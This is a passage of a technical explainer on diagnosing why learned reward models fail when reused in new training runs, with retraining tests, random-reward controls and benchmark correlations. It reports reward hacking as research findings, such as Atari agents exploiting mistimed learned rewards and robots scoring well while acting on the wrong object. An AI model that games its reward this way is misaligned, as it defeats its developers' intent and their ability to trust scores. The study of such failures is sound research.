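# Diagnosing why learned reward models fail in new training runs

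## Reward models, and what it means to reuse one in a new training run

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour. The score is meant to reflect how much people would approve of that behaviour. Developers use reward models in place of human judges during training, because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. They have used them to train simulated robots to run and language models to summarise, answer questions and decline harmful requests. Developers also evaluate behaviour with programmatic checks such as unit tests, language models prompted to act as judges, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a judge to apply.

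Developers usually build a reward model for one training run, but they can reuse it to train another system with little extra effort. Sometimes this works, but sometimes the new system earns high scores for behaviour that nobody wanted, even though the first system behaved well. Diagnosing such a failure requires knowing what the scores mean and what changed between the two runs.

### Policies, rewards and preference pairs

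Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. In each state, the policy chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the return. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is reduced to about 37% of its original value. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward typically arrives once, at the end of the response.

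Researchers write some reward functions by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker, which is rewarded for staying up and moving forward and penalized for effort. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. The two answers and a label recording the choice form a preference pair, and a reward model learns from thousands of these pairs.

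The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. If the reward model gives behaviours A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B imply a 73% preference for A. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the preference at 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels probable by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

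So the data never fix a zero point for the scores. In language-model training, both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the zero point is undetermined separately for each prompt. A response that scores 7 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores 4 on another.

In control tasks, the score of a clip is the sum of its step-by-step rewards. Labelling alternates with training, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) describe in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. A policy produces clips, a labeller compares them, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward model before producing the next clips. They call this policy the sampler. A new policy that trains afterwards on the frozen reward model is a relearner.

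### When different scores express the same goal

Two reward models can assign different rewards everywhere and still lead to the same behaviour. In the simplest case, one model's rewards are a positive multiple of the other's. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every policy's return by ten, so the best policy stays the same. (Scaling does change the implied preferences. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the implied probability of preferring the higher-scored option from 73% to 88%.) Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length. But if a policy can end an episode early, a constant bonus per step rewards it for prolonging the episode.

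Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious case, potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a task has two routes from start to end, one through state X and the other through state Y. Let Φ be 2 at the start, 10 at X, and 0 at Y and at the end. On the route through X, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to the reward for the first step and subtracts 10 from the second, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total change is −2. On the route through Y, shaping subtracts 2 from the first step and leaves the second unchanged, so the total change is also −2. Shaping therefore doesn't affect the comparison between the routes, although someone who inspected only the first step would conclude that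 the shaped reward strongly favours X.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this cancellation is general. Along any path the intermediate terms drop out, leaving −Φ at the starting state and a final term that vanishes over a long horizon. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop may carry positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than scaling or this kind of shaping can make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment.

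These guarantees concern the best policy, and real training may stop well short of it. Engineers add shaping rewards because they change how fast a policy learns. Settings such as the learning rate depend on the scale of the reward, so McKinney and colleagues normalise their learned rewards. Many algorithms also add a bonus for randomness or a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and rescaling the reward then changes its weight relative to that term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds that potential shaping preserves the policy that is optimal with a randomness bonus, but positive scaling generally does not.

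Two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can stop being equivalent in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 10 for the first and −8 for the second, so both reward functions favour the same policies. If the first outcome instead occurs nine times in ten, the averages become 1 and 8.2. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the data determine only such averages, the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the new environment behaves differently. Their theorem assumes that reward may depend on the next state, and it applies to demonstrations of expert behaviour more than to comparisons. Unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, with Bradley–Terry noise, would determine the reward of every step that can occur in the original environment, but not of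 steps that are impossible there and possible elsewhere.

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, provided that the reward model takes the next state as an input. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes how a reward that depends only on state and action can have the old environment's next state built into its shaping term, which then no longer cancels when the same actions lead to different states.

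### Reward models and value functions

A value function predicts how much reward a particular policy will collect from a given point onward. A network that learns this prediction during training is called a critic, and the algorithm uses it to work out which steps helped. A strong policy might correctly complete a half-finished proof 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, so the half-finished proof has a different value for each policy. A reward model, however, should give the finished proof the same score whichever policy wrote it. A sound reward model should therefore stay accurate as the policy changes, even though a critic becomes outdated.

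*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowledge of the policy matters. GPT-5 was asked to estimate the chance that a smaller model, the policy, would correctly finish a partly solved mathematics problem. Its mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. A much smaller critic trained on the policy's actual results reached 0.051, so GPT-5's general ability evidently did not make up for its unfamiliarity with the policy.

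In practice, reward models and critics overlap. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, observe that process reward models, which score each step of a solution, learn either whether a step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a right answer. The second kind is effectively a critic, so when it is reused, its scores still depend on the policy that generated its training data.

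It is less clear how quickly staleness becomes a problem. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to predict, at every point in a response, the score that the finished response would get. That prediction depends on which policy writes the rest of the response. Even so, when a frozen model of this kind served as the critic throughout a run of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy did about as well as with a conventional critic that kept learning. However, Nikulkov compared the policies by reward-model score, and a single run may not change a policy very much.

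Shan and colleagues also compared two designs of critic on increasingly unfamiliar problems. An ordinary critic turns its internal state directly into a number, while a generative critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Both had trained on the same policy's results on problems from a single collection. The table shows their mean squared errors, along with the study's own grading of the shift.

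| Test problems | Shift from training problems | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (the training collection) | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| Math500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage nearly doubles under the mild shift and more than doubles under the two larger ones, though it is slightly smaller at the high shift than at the moderate one. The raw errors do not rise steadily with the shift. Both critics did better on AIME24 than on their own training collection, perhaps because a policy that nearly always fails is easy to predict. The problems changed but the policy stayed the same, so the table does not test the effect of staleness. Policies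 trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% with an ordinary critic, but each step took roughly twice the computation. The table does not test reward models either, but they may show the same pattern, since Liu and colleagues' survey reports that reward models which output only a score struggle most on unfamiliar material.

### Why people reuse reward models, and what changes when they do

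The obvious reason to reuse a reward model is to save on labels. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with an older argument, that a reward function is inherently easier to transfer than a policy. A policy is fitted to one environment, and a small change in that environment can make it useless, whereas a description of what is worth achieving should still apply. McKinney and colleagues add that a developer may want to train a new policy with a better algorithm or a different architecture than existed when the labels were collected. Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning, to choose the best of several responses or to filter training data.

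A developer who only wanted the first policy can keep it and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but they argue that a method used this way has learned a policy with the help of a reward function and can't claim to have learned the reward. Reusing the reward model in a new training run tests whether the method did learn the reward.

"A new run" can mean several things:

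- **A new random seed.** The algorithm and task stay the same, but the policy starts from different initial weights and explores differently. This alone can be enough: in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues saw relearners fail on reward models whose samplers had run well.
- **A new starting model.** Language-model policies begin from a pretrained model, and another one brings its own habits of length, format and phrasing.
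- **A new algorithm, or more training.** A stronger optimiser, or the same one left running for longer, can reach behaviour that the sampler never produced.
- **New prompts or a new environment.** A robot may move from simulation to a real floor, or a language model from mathematics to medicine. Liu and colleagues report that reward models often lose accuracy when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes.

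Developers often change several of these at once, and a bad result then does not reveal which change was responsible.

### What counts as a transfer failure

Since different scores can express the same goal, comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number is no test. Arora and Doshi explain why comparing policies state by state is not much better: two policies may differ in a single state, and that state may decide the whole task. They recommend measuring the value lost, and for a reused reward model this quantity is the regret:

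regret = true return of the best available policy − true return of the policy trained on the reward model.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter measure. They take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward in each of a set of environments, compute how much true value it loses there, and report the worst case. Because each policy is assumed to be optimal, none of the loss comes from unfinished training. A policy trained in practice may fall short of optimal, so an experimenter also needs a control run trained on the true reward. Suppose the best possible true return is 100, a policy trained on the true reward reaches 90, and a policy trained for equally long on the reused reward model reaches 30. The regret is 70, but 10 of those points would have been lost even with the true reward.

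A transfer failure is a new run in which the policy either scores well on the reused reward model but badly on the true reward, or fails to improve when it would have improved with a sound reward. Regret is high in both cases, but it can be calculated exactly only when the true reward is known, which in practice means in synthetic experiments. For language models, human raters or a stronger reward model have to substitute for the true reward.

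Overoptimisation can look much like a transfer failure, but it happens within a single run. The policy improves for a while, then its true quality stalls or falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Stopping earlier would have given a good policy. In a transfer failure, there may never have been a good point to stop, and comparing the run with another reveals the problem. A new policy trained with a reused reward model can suffer from both.

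The other problem lies in the policy. For example, a policy trained in a maze whose exit is always in the top right corner, with a correct reward for reaching the exit, may learn to head for the corner instead. If the exit is then moved, the policy will go to the wrong place even though the reward is still correct. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward model helps show whether the policy or the reward model is at fault. A low score for standing in an empty corner suggests that the problem is in the policy. If the score is high, the reward model is also rewarding the wrong behaviour, and retraining on it would teach the policy the same mistake again.

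## Freezing the reward model and training a new policy

The most direct way to learn whether a reward model will support a second training run is to do one. In a retraining test, the developer freezes the reward model, trains new policies on it from scratch, and evaluates them with a different measure. The success of the sampler, the original policy, can't show whether the finished reward model can train a new policy, because the sampler learned from a series of earlier versions, with new labels after each one to correct whatever it had just begun to do. A relearner, the new policy, trains only on the final version and gets no such corrections.

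### The procedure

The test has five steps. Each needs its own record, because a bad result is hard to interpret afterwards without one.

1. Freeze the reward model. Save its weights and anything else that affects its scores, such as the scaling of its inputs and outputs. Note which sampler, seed and labels it came from.
2. Start several new policies. A simulated robot starts from random weights and a language model from its usual pretrained checkpoint. Neither should start from the sampler, which already behaves well. Record the seed, the checkpoint, its score before training, and the hardware and batch settings.
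3. Train each policy with the sampler's algorithm and settings, and for as long as the sampler trained, unless one of these is the thing under test. Log the reward model's score throughout and save samples of behaviour at regular intervals.
4. Score the saved behaviour by the true reward or, if nobody can compute it, by human raters or a gold reward model. Count the kinds of failure as well as the average.
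5. Compare the results with the sampler's, and with control runs that use the true reward and a random one.

The scaling in step 1 is easy to overlook. McKinney and colleagues normalised the reward with a moving average while the reward model was still learning, but passed its raw output through a separate normaliser in the retraining runs. In HalfCheetah they used soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for randomness, so changing the reward's scale can change the result.

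The ranking of two reward models can also depend on when in training their policies are compared. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, and then trained story-writing policies on the judges' choices. A larger frozen judge served as the gold reward model and rated the policies every ten steps on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. One policy learned from a trained judge that reasons before deciding. Its gold rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. Another policy, which learned from an untrained version of the same judge, never reached such a high peak but was rated 542 at step 460. The trained judge therefore looks better when the policies are compared at their peaks but worse when they are compared at the end. Developers should choose the comparison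 point in advance or report both the peak and final ratings.

Their results also depend heavily on the gold model. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all of those stories, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on stories from a heavily trained policy. The gold model, the smaller judges and the policies also came from one model family and may share blind spots. Raychev and colleagues fitted a separate Elo scale for each judge, so a rating of 600 from one judge doesn't mean the same as 600 from another. Developers can compare only the direction in which the ratings move, and it is a warning sign if the reward model's rating rises while the gold rating falls.

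*CriticHack* (2026) describes robots trained on a learned reward that scores images. In simulation and on a physical robot, task success rose during training, but so did the rate at which the robot acted on the wrong object, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Most of the initial policy's failures made little progress and scored low. Wrong-object failures looked like progress and scored higher, so training replaced some low-scoring failures with successes and others with wrong-object failures.

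### Frozen reward models in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of the retraining test in about half a page. The agents learned nine Atari games without seeing the score, first from human demonstrations and then from comparisons between clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program labelled the comparisons by preferring the clip that had earned more points, so the game score served as the true reward. A full run used 6,800 labels over 50 million agent steps. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

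The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside their reward models, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Plots of one run from each of these three games show the reward model's score climbing while the game score collapses.

Ibarz and colleagues had listed two possible problems when the labels come from the game score: the reward model might fail to fit its data, or the agent might fail to maximise the learned reward. Neither describes well what happened in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward models came fairly close to the best fit that the labels allowed and the new agents maximised the learned reward too well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward even tracked the true one on play by the original agent, which had trained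 alongside the reward model, but the new agent played differently.

The researchers point to timing as one source of loopholes. The learned reward matched the score less closely over stretches of 25 steps than over stretches of 1,000, and an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives the reward just before the event that earns the points, an agent might collect it repeatedly without completing the event.

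Such loopholes don't last during joint training, because once the exploit becomes common, clips of it reach the labeller, who marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, and took this as a reason to keep a human labelling throughout. The finding is less encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a reward model, because new labels helped keep the first agent from exploiting the reward model, and a saved model doesn't come with a supply of them.

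The experiment wasn't designed to find the cause, and it didn't vary the conditions under which the reward models had learned. McKinney and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether choosing the reward model whose own agent had done best made the test as favorable as it seems.

### Better samplers, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues wanted to know what makes the failure more or less severe. Their main task was HalfCheetah, where the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, about 40 in each of 50 rounds. A program labelled the comparisons according to the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise.

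The experimenters varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds and kept the number of labels fixed. The sampler's total budget ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. At each budget, they produced ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, for 50 relearning runs. The relearners used the same algorithm and hyperparameters as the sampler.

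Samplers that trained longer earned higher true returns, as expected, but the relearners trained on their reward models did worse. A developer who chose among these reward models by the samplers' returns would have picked the ones that produced the worst new policies.

The labelled clips may explain why. A sampler that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds soon runs well, so most of its comparisons are between two good clips. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, the clips cluster at high true reward, while a dataset from the 1-million-step setting covers the range from poor to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues think that a reward model trained on the first kind of dataset overfits to good running and has learned little about the transition from bad to good. The sampler made that transition early, under earlier versions of the reward model. A relearner begins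 with random movements and has to make the transition under the final version, which may not be able to score slightly better movements above slightly worse ones at that stage.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. They didn't test it directly, for instance by adding poor clips to the 8-million-step data while leaving the sampler alone. A longer budget also produces a different sampler, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sampler's skill from that of the clips it supplied.

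### Two grid worlds

McKinney and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which they could inspect the reward of every state. In "stay inside", an agent moves around a 20 × 20 grid, where a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside half from an outside half. Rewards range from −1 to +10, and the agent does well by staying inside. Reward learning used 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips, a tenth of them from random behaviour. The relearner's policy is the best one under the learned reward, with a small bonus for randomness. The grid is small enough that the experimenters could calculate this policy directly instead of training it, so bad luck in training can't explain a failure here.

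Across 20 seeds, some relearners that used a single reward network did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the experimenters averaged the rewards of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so looking only at their performance would not have shown the ensemble's benefit.

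The samplers spent most of their time inside, so few clips came from the outside half. With so little data there, a single network sometimes gave outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell, and the relearner went to them. Averaging the rewards from several networks tends to flatten such peaks.

In the grid, the policy reaches a state that the reward model scores too highly. McKinney and colleagues propose a different failure for HalfCheetah, in which the policy lacks the guidance to get started. The logs can help distinguish the two, since the reward model's score should be high in the first case and may stay low in the second.

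In a still smaller grid, 10 × 10, the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. As the sampler's budget grew, samplers and relearners both improved and then levelled off, with relearners slightly ahead. The experimenters also measured the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true one. EPIC removes differences due to potential shaping and scale, then compares the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. By this measure, the reward model began to deteriorate once the sampler's budget passed 400,000 steps, but the best route was unaffected and the relearners did no worse.

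McKinney and colleagues suggest that the grid is too small for gradual decline. Either the sampler finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, and a relearner will match it, or the sampler explores too little and reward learning fails altogether. They caution that their true rewards were simple (in HalfCheetah, essentially linear in the model's inputs), that the failures in Atari may have another cause, and that remedies such as ensembles or shorter sampler training may not work at larger scale.

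### A control run on the true reward

A relearner may score badly because of the reward model, or because it couldn't have learned the task from any reward. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's guide, Verma (2026) recommends first checking whether a model can learn the task when it earns some reward but its solve rate stays flat. The control run tests this by training on the true reward, or on the gold reward model if there is no true reward.

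When Ibarz and colleagues trained their algorithm on the true reward, it averaged 106,000 points in Hero, 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge and 42,500 in Private Eye. Its failures with frozen reward models therefore don't come from an inability to play those games. Training on the true reward doesn't set an upper limit on the score, since agents trained jointly with a reward model averaged 52,000 in Private Eye.

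In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually detailed set of control runs for language models. They took snapshots of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, from 37 points in its original training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on generated arithmetic problems. In one set of runs, a program checked the answers and rewarded correct ones, so these runs in effect used the true reward.

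Two of the snapshots, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, initially solved 3.5% of test problems. After identical training on correct rewards, the best of four runs from the earlier snapshot reached 8.5%, and the best from the later one reached 55%. So you can't tell from a starting score how much a policy can learn. If a developer had trained the earlier snapshot with a reused reward model and reached 8%, the reward model would have looked useless, even though correct rewards only raised the score to 8.5%.

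One true-reward run may not be enough either. A snapshot from early in mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen data, began at 19%. Three of its four runs on correct rewards ended between 22.5% and 26.5%, and the fourth reached 90.5%. The snapshots immediately before and after this one reached at least 98.5% in every run. A single failed relearner from that snapshot would therefore provide almost no evidence about its reward model.

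### A control run on random rewards

The opposite control tests whether a policy would have improved without useful feedback. Mao and colleagues repeated their runs but replaced the answer check with a coin toss, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn a reward.

They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt (four in this case) and compares their rewards. Response *i* receives the advantage

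A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1. If all four coins had landed the other way, every advantage would have had the opposite sign. Averaged over all possible tosses, then, the basic update is zero. But a training run gets only one sequence of tosses, and it drifts in some direction. The responses that the model tends to produce influence which direction that is.

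Mao and colleagues prove that the rewards carry no information about correctness. Suppose two runs have the same starting model, prompts and random draws, but use different programs to decide which answers are correct. The first responses and coin-toss rewards are identical, so the first updates are too, and the same holds at every later step. Changing the definition of a correct answer therefore doesn't affect the training, so the model can't have learned that definition from the rewards.

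Some models improved anyway. The table gives the range of final accuracies at three points in OLMo-2's training.

| Snapshot | Accuracy before | After correct rewards (4 runs) | After random rewards (8 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.5% | 0.0–2.0% | 0.0–2.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2.0–13.0% |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% |

At the third snapshot, four of the eight runs on random rewards finished between 59% and 77.5%, and two of the other four finished below their starting accuracy. A relearner starting from this snapshot could gain 60 points even with a worthless reward model. Its gain over the starting score is poor evidence that it learned anything from the reward model, so the random-reward runs are the better baseline.

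Some of the gain may have little to do with arithmetic. The scoring program first looked for an answer in the requested format and, if it found none, tried other clues, ending with the last number in the response. When only the requested format counted, the four high-scoring runs in the table all scored zero. Another model, OLMo-3 at the end of pretraining, sometimes answered the question and then wrote a new one, so the program picked up the wrong number. Cutting the text off before the new question raised the model's accuracy from 15.5% to 53% without further training. A model could therefore gain a lot under such a scorer just by learning when to stop. A random-reward run helps check for this kind of scoring problem, as well as for problems with the reward model.

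The random-reward runs differed from the correct-reward runs in more than the reward. Their training loss included a small extra term, and there were twice as many of them, which gives more chances of an extreme result. The size of the effect also varied between snapshots. Across the twelve mid-training snapshots, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Mao and colleagues didn't study learned reward models, so applying their control here extends their method.

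A reasonable random-reward baseline for a reward model would shuffle its scores among the responses to each prompt. This keeps the scores' size and spread but removes their connection to quality. Control tasks in which episodes can end early need a different precaution, because random rewards with a positive average act like a constant bonus per step. A simulated walker could learn to stay upright from that bonus alone.

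If a developer trains eight relearners and reports the one with the highest gold score, that choice reintroduces information from the gold reward model. Mao and colleagues show that selecting one of eight runs conveys at most three bits, since three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight. At the third snapshot, that is enough to pick a model at 77.5% over one at 2.5%.

Together, the two controls narrow down the fault:

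| True reward | Random reward | Reused reward model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy improves | No gain | Improves about as much as with the true reward | The reward model works for this policy |
| Policy improves | No gain | Its score rises, true quality doesn't | It rewards the wrong behaviour |
| Policy improves | No gain | Neither its score nor true quality rises | It gives too little guidance |
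| Policy improves | Similar gain | Similar gain | The gain is no evidence for the reward model |
| No gain | No gain | No gain | The policy or the set-up can't learn the task, so the test says nothing about the reward model |

### Variation between otherwise identical runs

All of these comparisons assume that a difference between two runs is more than chance variation. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much runs can differ when the reward stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. A program checked the answers and rewarded only correct ones. The starting model had already learned to admit failure, and the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged this.

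Across 20 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the trained models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles. They admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures, and the standard deviation of this admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The average admission rate barely changed, from 68% before training to 63% after, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below. A researcher who ran the training only once could therefore have concluded either that it makes models more honest about failure or that it makes them less honest.

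The same mistake is easy to make in a retraining test. Suppose the sampler admits 85% of its failures and a relearner admits 30%. That gap alone would not show that the reward model had failed to pass the behaviour on, because Feng and colleagues saw a wider spread with an exact reward that never changed.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove the problem. In one experiment, the seed and the data order stayed the same and only the way the hardware split each batch of examples changed. The split wouldn't affect the updates in exact arithmetic, but it changes how the computer rounds its results. Across six such configurations, admissions ranged from 19% to 85%, while the solve rate stayed between 33% and 46%. Repeating a run on an unchanged configuration reproduced it exactly all five times. To repeat a run, a developer therefore needs a record of the hardware and batch settings as well as the seed.

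Runs can also start to differ late in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, halfway through, and continued it ten times with different random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. The spread was usually much smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The researchers put a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question", into the training examples with no rule about when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, all 20 runs followed that rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. This suggests that behaviour tends to be consistent across runs when training specifies it clearly, but can drift otherwise. When relearners disagree about a behaviour,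 a useful check is whether the reward model's scores depend on it. If they hardly do, relearners could disagree about that behaviour however well the reward model captures everything else.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces the variation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, applying one to failed answers cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 19 to 9 percentage points, though the model also solved fewer puzzles. Runs being compared should therefore also use the same penalty strength.

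The instability varies between models. Smaller experiments with models from the Gemma and Phi families didn't show the same large spread, and in larger Qwen models the solve rate varied more as well. Developers therefore need to measure normal variation in their own model instead of using a figure from someone else's.

McKinney and colleagues trained five relearners on each of ten reward models, which makes it possible to separate differences between reward models from chance in the relearners' training. If all five relearners fail on one reward model and all five succeed on another, the reward models differ. If every reward model produces some successes and some failures, chance in the relearners' training plays a large part. The 50 relearning runs are not 50 independent tests of a reward-learning method, because the five runs that share a reward model also share its faults.

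## Cheaper tests, and how well they predict failure

A thorough retraining test takes a lot of compute. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 relearners for each sampler budget, and the control runs add to that. Developers choosing a reward model therefore usually run lighter tests, in which they check its choices between existing responses, measure its distance from the true reward, or extrapolate from the early part of a run. These tests predict how well a reward model ranks given responses much better than they predict what a new policy will do after training on it.

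### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The test that takes the least compute is to hold out some preference pairs from training and measure how often the finished reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing would get 50%. The test doesn't require training a policy. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so the scores' arbitrary scale and lack of a fixed zero point don't affect it.

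Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked how well this number predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from one language model, Llama-3-instruct-8B, and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then took a turn as the gold reward model while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured how much of the possible gain survived:

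(gold score after training on the copy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score).

If a policy scores 50 before training, 60 after training on the gold model and 57 after training on the copy, the ratio is 7/10, or 0.7. Dividing by the gain from the gold model accounts for how much the policy could have learned at all, as the true-reward control run does.

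Accuracy on the original RewardBench, a widely used collection of preference pairs, predicted this ratio moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy could still differ widely.

Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-N results. For PPO, the best pairs were a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further and the reward model has to rank responses near the top of the quality range. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation a little. Drawing the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently help, although developers often assume it will. On mathematics prompts, accuracy hardly predicted PPO results on mathematics (a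 correlation of 0.15).

A simple model shows what a developer could learn from accuracy in the best case. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, and half of any increase in its score is an increase in true reward. At 90% accuracy, that share is about 90%. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never lowers the true reward, but the true reward rises by less than the score.

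Wen and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern. When one of their ten models served as the gold standard, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-N selection grew stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every copy, including copies about as accurate as those of the first model. Independent noise can't cause a fall, so these copies must have made systematic errors that high-scoring responses shared. Such errors can't be detected from average accuracy.

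Wen and colleagues' experiment was also easier than most cases of reuse. The reward models and the policy all started from the same language model, and the reward models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong. A developer who reuses a reward model often trains a policy from a different model family.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduces a harder successor to RewardBench and compares its scores with two kinds of downstream use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, so that few reward models could have trained on them.

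In most domains of RewardBench 2, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and passes only if the good one scores highest, so random guessing earns 25%. Other questions have several good answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, every correct colour should score above every wrong answer, and the gap between red and green should be no larger than the gap between either colour and a wrong answer. Scores are about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The leading reward model averaged 84.1 across the six domains but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

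The first downstream test was best-of-16. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard test collections, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models picked its favourite, and the experimenters graded the picks. Average benchmark score and average best-of-16 performance correlated at 0.87. (This is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line.)

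That figure depends on the choice of generator. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger language models as generators, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the picks no longer separated good reward models from bad ones. Many of the 113 reward models came from the team's own training sweeps and shared starting models and data, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Still, the result strongly supports using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N.

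### Where the benchmark stops predicting training results

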